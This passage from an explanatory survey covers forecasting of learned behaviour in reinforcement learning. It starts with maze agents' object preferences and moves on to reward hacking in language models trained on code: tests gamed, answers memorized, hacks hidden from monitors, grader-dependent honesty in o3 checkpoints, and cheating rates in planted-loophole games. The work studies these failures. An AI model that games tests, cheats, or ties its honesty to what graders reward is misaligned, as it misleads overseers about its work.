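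They first trained 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents with only the goal object in the maze. They then trained 190 more agents whose training included distractors, objects that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298. They tested each agent on every pair of objects from a set of 24, which gave 276 test environments, and ran 100 episodes in each. The test objects included green ones, circles and hollow diamonds, which had never been goals in training.

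Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences between two objects it had never seen together. To test whether agents had them anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's choices. The scores then predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how coherent the preferences were, but it isn't a forecast from training, because the scores came from the same agent's behaviour in other tests.

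The preferences followed several patterns:

- Shape usually counted for more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses of any colour to other red objects. There were exceptions, and an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds.
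- A shared feature blocked new learning. After training on red diamonds, a second stage on red crosses strengthened the preference for red, but gave the agent much less interest in crosses than training on red crosses alone.

The first pattern is the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, and it differs from the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues reported in image classifiers. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that "shape before colour" will hold for other objects and networks.

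### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 elsewhere.
2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw. The ten numbers in w represent what the agent has learned so far. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature affects another.
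3. Turn values into choices. Between objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither in time.
4. Simulate a training stage by adjusting w in small steps to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is the entropy of that outcome, which keeps p below 1. The constant τ sets how far below.
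5. Start the next stage from the w that the last one left behind.

Without distractors, each step changes w by

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

where φ and v belong to the goal. The change stops when v reaches 1/τ. Geometrically, each stage moves w by the shortest route to a point where the current goal has that value, and leaves everything else as it was. Early goals persist for this reason.

For example, with the fitted τ = 0.698, every goal ends its stage with a value of about 1.43. An untrained agent gives a red cross a value of −1.38, so training on red crosses has to add 2.82. Because the entry for cross in the fitted matrix is much larger than the entry for red, most of this increase carries over to a blue cross, which rises from −1.19 to 0.57. A red diamond rises only from −1.76 to −0.94. When offered both, the simulated agent reaches the blue cross first in 56% of episodes, the red diamond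 first in 12% and neither in 32%.

The blocking effect follows from the same arithmetic. After a first stage on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of about −0.04. The second stage needs to add only 1.48, and the cross shape gains about half as much as it would have without the first stage.

### How good the predictions were

The method has 57 constants: τ, a starting value for w, and the 55 free entries of S. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of some agents, then predicted other agents' choices from those agents' pipelines alone. They scored the predictions by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones and is 0 when they match.

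| Method | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out pipelines | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using the last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Same, without links between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
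| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

For the second column of scores, a quarter of the pipelines were held out at a time, and the loss barely rose. The last two columns are harder tests because the method had seen no pipeline of the kind it was predicting, but it still did about twice as well as assigning equal chances. Fitting a separate value for every feature to each agent's own choices gives a loss of 0.125, the lowest possible for any method that adds up feature values.

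The table also shows that the earlier stages of training matter, since predictions based only on the last stage are much worse. The order of the stages matters less, and ignoring it barely worsens the predictions in three of the four tests. However, Brown and Young had observed clear order effects in agents whose two goals shared a feature, and they suggest that their model does not yet fully capture those effects.

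The method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the comparison left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Leaving out those episodes can't change which object the agent preferred, so the second figure is presumably lower because some close pairs no longer counted as ties. Both figures use constants fitted to all the agents, so they measure fit rather than forecasting accuracy.

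This method is level 5 on the five-level scale because its constants come from the behaviour of other trained agents, though those agents were the same size as the ones whose behaviour it predicted. The researchers made the predictions after all the agents had finished training, so this is a retrospective test of forecasting, but a fair one for the held-out pipelines.

### What the predictor leaves out

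The inputs are the features of the objects and the sequence of training goals. They do not include the credit-assignment horizon, the memory the task requires, or the task's algebraic structure. These properties hardly varied in these data, so including them could not have helped. Every agent saw the whole maze, had at most 200 steps to reach an object, and received its reward on arrival.

Brown and Young used one network architecture and one training algorithm, and trained each agent from a single random seed. They argue that the many symmetrical pipelines serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change an agent's preference between colour and shape, so part of the remaining error may be due to chance, and no description of the pipeline could remove it.

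The list of features also limits which proxies the method can predict. The method can predict that an agent trained on red crosses will go to a blue cross, but without new features it could not have predicted that the CoinRun agent would run right, because a direction is not a property of any object in the maze.

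## Reward hacking in language models, forecast before the training run

Goal misgeneralization can occur with a correct reward, but reward hacking requires a flaw in the reward. Training on more varied levels taught the CoinRun agents to go for the coin, but it would not help if exploiting a flaw increased the reward on every level.

Reward hacking also happens during training, so engineers can see it before conditions change. However, they have to look at what the model did, because its score can be misleading. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned to exploit small loopholes. In some cases, the models' normal performance score stayed the same or improved while the exploit became more common.

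The most direct forecasts concern language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. Automatic tests determine the reward, and a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem. Deng and colleagues give two reasons to forecast such hacks and not only try to prevent them. Loopholes become harder to find and close as training environments grow more complex, and penalizing hacks that a monitor catches can teach a model to hide them. If some loopholes will remain, engineers can at least choose a training method that delays hacking.

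### The initial hacking rate

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on nearly a thousand programming exercises. They used two environments with different loopholes. In one, the model could influence the tests used to grade its code. In the other, it could pass a few visible examples without solving the problem. An attempt received 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the full tests or the weaker check, so a successful hack received the same reward as a correct solution.

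The forecast concerns the onset of hacking under a given *recipe*. Onset is the point at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. A recipe consists of the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

In Deng and colleagues' training runs, how often a model hacked before training did not determine when hacking took over, though they cite earlier work by Jessica Li in which the initial rate was informative about the onset. One of their models with a higher initial rate took substantially longer to reach the threshold than another with a lower rate. Even with the same starting model, the onset moved when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate.

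The initial frequencies also did not predict which kind of hack would dominate. In the environment with visible examples, many of the programs that passed only those examples were genuine but incorrect attempts to solve the task. Far fewer had memorized the expected answers, yet memorizing came to dominate.

### Simulating a training run

Like latent policy gradients, SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, tracks a short description of the model's behaviour instead of its weights.

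For each problem, the simulator keeps track of the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It starts from two numbers measured on the model before reinforcement learning:

z_correct = log(p_correct / p_other)  and  z_hack = log(p_hack / p_other)

Two offsets, Δ_correct and Δ_hack, start at zero and record what training has changed. The current probability of a hack is

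P(hack) = e^(z_hack + Δ_hack) / (e^(z_correct + Δ_correct) + e^(z_hack + Δ_hack) + 1)

Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. If training raises Δ_hack to 3 and leaves Δ_correct at zero, the model will hack 17% of the time. If Δ_hack reaches 5, it will hack 60% of the time.

Each simulated training step has four parts:

1. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw the required number of attempts on each at random from the current probabilities.
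2. Give each attempt the score (q − μ) / σ, where q is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts on the same problem.
3. Turn the scores into an update signal g = A · Δ + b for each behaviour on each problem. The term b raises or lowers the offset directly, and A amplifies or dampens the change so far.
4. Average g with the signals from earlier steps, scale the result by the learning rate, and add it to Δ.

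The scores are modeled on GRPO, the training algorithm used in the real runs, which also compares each attempt with others on the same problem. This comparison helps explain why a rare hack can spread. If the model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, and one hack earns 3.5 points while the other attempts earn 0.5, the hack's score is 3.87. On an easier problem where eight of the other attempts are correct and also earn 3.5 points, the same hack would score 0.88.

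The simulator must also represent how hacking spreads between problems. Each problem has a short list of learned numbers that determines how strongly attempts on it affect other problems, and another list that determines how strongly attempts on other problems affect it. These numbers and the sampled attempts together give A and b. The researchers fitted the numbers to complete records of reference runs to maximise the probability of the behaviour observed at each step.

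### Ten small runs and eight new recipes

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to forecast training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. One recipe differed from the original ten runs only in model size. The others also changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts.

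Each recipe had ten real runs, which the researchers kept out of the fitting. As a baseline, they used five of these runs to predict the other five, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The simulator's forecasts came from 100 simulated runs per recipe.

| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation of onsets across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
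| Loss for forecasts of early onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator can predict onset better than five real runs of the target recipe because onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is a noisy estimate. The median of a hundred simulated runs is much less noisy.

Both methods had zero error on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. The researchers set the onset to the last step for any run that stayed below the threshold, so hacking probably never became dominant there. If so, this recipe doesn't test the forecast of timing. Without it, the average errors would be 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs.

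The last row of the table scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached the threshold, with a heavier penalty for forecasts that are too late than for those that are too early. This score matters most to an engineer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over, and the simulator did barely better on it than five real runs.

The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 49 hours for a single run of the larger model. But the forecasts also relied on 1,024 attempts at every problem by the larger model before training, or about a million attempts in total. That is some 20 times as many as the model would make in an average run with the standard settings. Engineers have to collect these attempts only once for each starting model, so the method saves the most computing when they want to compare many recipes.

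### Choosing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a *curriculum*, the order in which a model meets its training problems. They simulated a set of hand-designed curricula meant to delay hacking and picked the four most promising. They trained real models on those four only after choosing them, so this is a forecast in the strict sense.

They compared these curricula with four ordinary ones, which put the problems in random order, the easiest first, or the most hackable first or last. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with the chosen curricula, and the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly before that point. Across all eight curricula, the simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79.

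The experiment did not include real runs with hand-designed curricula that the simulator had ranked low, so some of the delay may come from the designs themselves rather than from the simulator's ranking.

Hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did with many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hardest problems for later in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Hacking also tended to begin earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. If a model hacks in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one hack is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64.

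### The same pool of problems

All the target recipes used problems from the same pool as the reference runs. This is a serious limitation because the simulator learns separate numbers for each problem and has none for problems it hasn't seen, so the results don't show whether it could forecast hacking on a new set of tasks. The researchers also fitted it separately for each of the two loopholes and didn't test whether what it learned from one would help with the other.

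The method also requires a detector that can determine whether each attempt is a hack. The method forecasts when a known kind of hack will take over, but it can't identify a loophole that nobody has noticed. In a large training run with many environments, the unknown loopholes may matter most.

### How traits spread

A forecast for new tasks would need more general laws about which behaviours training makes more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection shifts a population's average trait. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response, such as whether it agrees with the user, and let T be the average of s over all the model's responses. After one training step, T changes by

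ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. The equation holds for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the response. Traits defined by the network's internal activations need an extra term, because the same response can have a different score after the update.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's responses agree with the user. If a training step makes each of these 1.3 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.12, and the share that agrees rises to 52%. This can happen even if agreement is not part of the reward's definition, as long as agreeing responses happen to receive higher rewards.

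Soubki and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice arithmetic with a small language model. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the model received a reward only for the correct answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The sum of the covariances over all training steps closely matched the measured change.

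This is an ordinary shortcut rather than a reward hack, because the reward was correct. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is much more accurate than guessing. A forecaster who knew how accurate the suggestions were could have identified them as a possible proxy at level 2.

Calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the training step, so the equation alone cannot predict a trait in advance. A forecast also needs a theory of what ω will be.

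### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, offers such a theory for *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. This differs from reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that notices a way to cheat the tests. If the model refrains because it expects a grader to catch it, it is reward-seeking but not hacking. A simple game-playing agent that stumbles on an exploit is hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward.

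In the toy model, the average reward in one environment is

R = p · x + (1 − p) · y

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt, x is its average reward when it does, and y is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls y the *local skill*, because it comes from habits that work in that environment but may not work elsewhere. The difference x − y is the *skill gap*.

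Training can raise R by making reward-seeking more common or by improving either skill. A skill improves faster the more often the model uses it, and its *learnability* determines how much this practice improves it. What the model learns in one environment may also transfer to others.

A numerical example shows why the number of environments matters. If training follows the gradient of R and all quantities are equally learnable, the push towards reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(x − y), and the push on the local skill is (1 − p)y(1 − y). Both pushes act on log-odds, which keeps the quantities between 0 and 1. For a model that rarely thinks about reward, with p = 0.001, x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, the push towards reward-seeking is about 0.0003, compared with about 0.21 for the local skill. The local skill will therefore close the gap between y and x long before reward-seeking becomes common.

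If the model trains on 1,000 such environments at once, and the habit of thinking about reward transfers perfectly between them, the pushes on that habit add up to about 0.30, while the push on each local skill is still 0.21 if those skills don't transfer at all. Reward-seeking then has time to spread while it still has an advantage.

*Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments for which reward-seeking wins. It is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. In the example, the push depends on p times the number of environments, so a habit that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. Simulations with up to 10,000 different environments gave a similar pattern.

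These results depend on several assumptions:

- Reward-seeking has an initial advantage, or the model can quickly learn to do it well.
- Reward-seeking transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. In the example, if both transferred perfectly, both pushes would be 1,000 times larger and diversity would make no difference.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help the model when it does think about reward.
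- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and transfers from different environments simply add up.

The post calls its assumption of separate skills probably unrealistic and warns against taking the details seriously. It proposes tests in which researchers would give language models known skill gaps, train them on different numbers of environments, and measure how much transfers. A reader's comment under *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across many environments but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favour general skills that designers want, which the toy model doesn't include as competitors to reward-seeking.

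Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, with no special advantage over the others, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate how reinforcement learning can amplify behaviours that are common at the start of training. The factor p in the push towards reward-seeking has this effect, since a more common habit gets reinforced more often.

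*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers report that they verified it empirically across training pipelines and models.

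### Reward-seeking in a real training run

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking at several points in one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They could not rely on the model's answers about its motives or on its written reasoning, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

Instead, they changed those beliefs by training two copies of the model at each point on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. For example, if the first copy uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points.

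A second authority with the opposite preference helps rule out other explanations. If the documents only made the style more familiar, both copies should use it more often. If the model assumed that users want whatever graders reward, documents that contradict this should weaken the effect.

The grader gap tended to grow between the early and late checkpoints. It stayed small when the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities. In two tests where the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a report, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

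To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models that others had deliberately trained to hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b but much less in a version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less strongly.

The researchers measured checkpoints that already existed, so this finding about training is not a forecast. It also comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applies the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and does not replicate the effect. A forecaster therefore can't assume that more reinforcement learning always leads to more reward-seeking. The toy model allows for both results, depending on how varied the training is and how often the starting model thinks about reward, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary either one.

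### Task difficulty and hacking in finished models

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied models that had already finished training. The models played text-based games with access to a simulated file system that contained opportunities to cheat. Because the researchers had planted these opportunities, a program could detect every use of them without a human or another model as judge.

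In one experiment, five models played a word-guessing game, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Harder levels had fewer guesses, more disks or more thoroughly shuffled tiles. For most models and games, the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten games.

Someone designing a task can control the number of disks or guesses, so they could base a level 1 forecast on this kind of difficulty. The game results do not directly show that harder problems also make hacking take over sooner in training, because the models' weights did not change during play. It is still a natural prediction, since a hack scores higher under GRPO when few other attempts succeed, and the early hacking that Deng and colleagues found when easy problems came first would also support it.

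When models played ten word games in a row in one conversation, with the earlier games still in context, they often took several games to find the hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Forbidding hacks in the instructions made them less common but did not eliminate them.

Roth and colleagues also compared 12 models on 21 games with four kinds of hack. They let each model play three games in a row and counted the series as hacked if the model cheated in any game. The average rate was 17.2%. The table shows six of the models.

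| Model | Average over four kinds of hack | Lowest kind | Highest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 7.2% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.3% | 2.9% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 5.7% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 0% | 56.3% |

A model's rate for one kind of hack poorly predicted its rate for another. GLM-5.1, for instance, read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of series but looked up a hidden solution in only 10%. These figures date from May 2026 and do not cover the newest models. They also depend on how easy the planted opportunities were to find, so they are not estimates of how often the same models hack in ordinary use.
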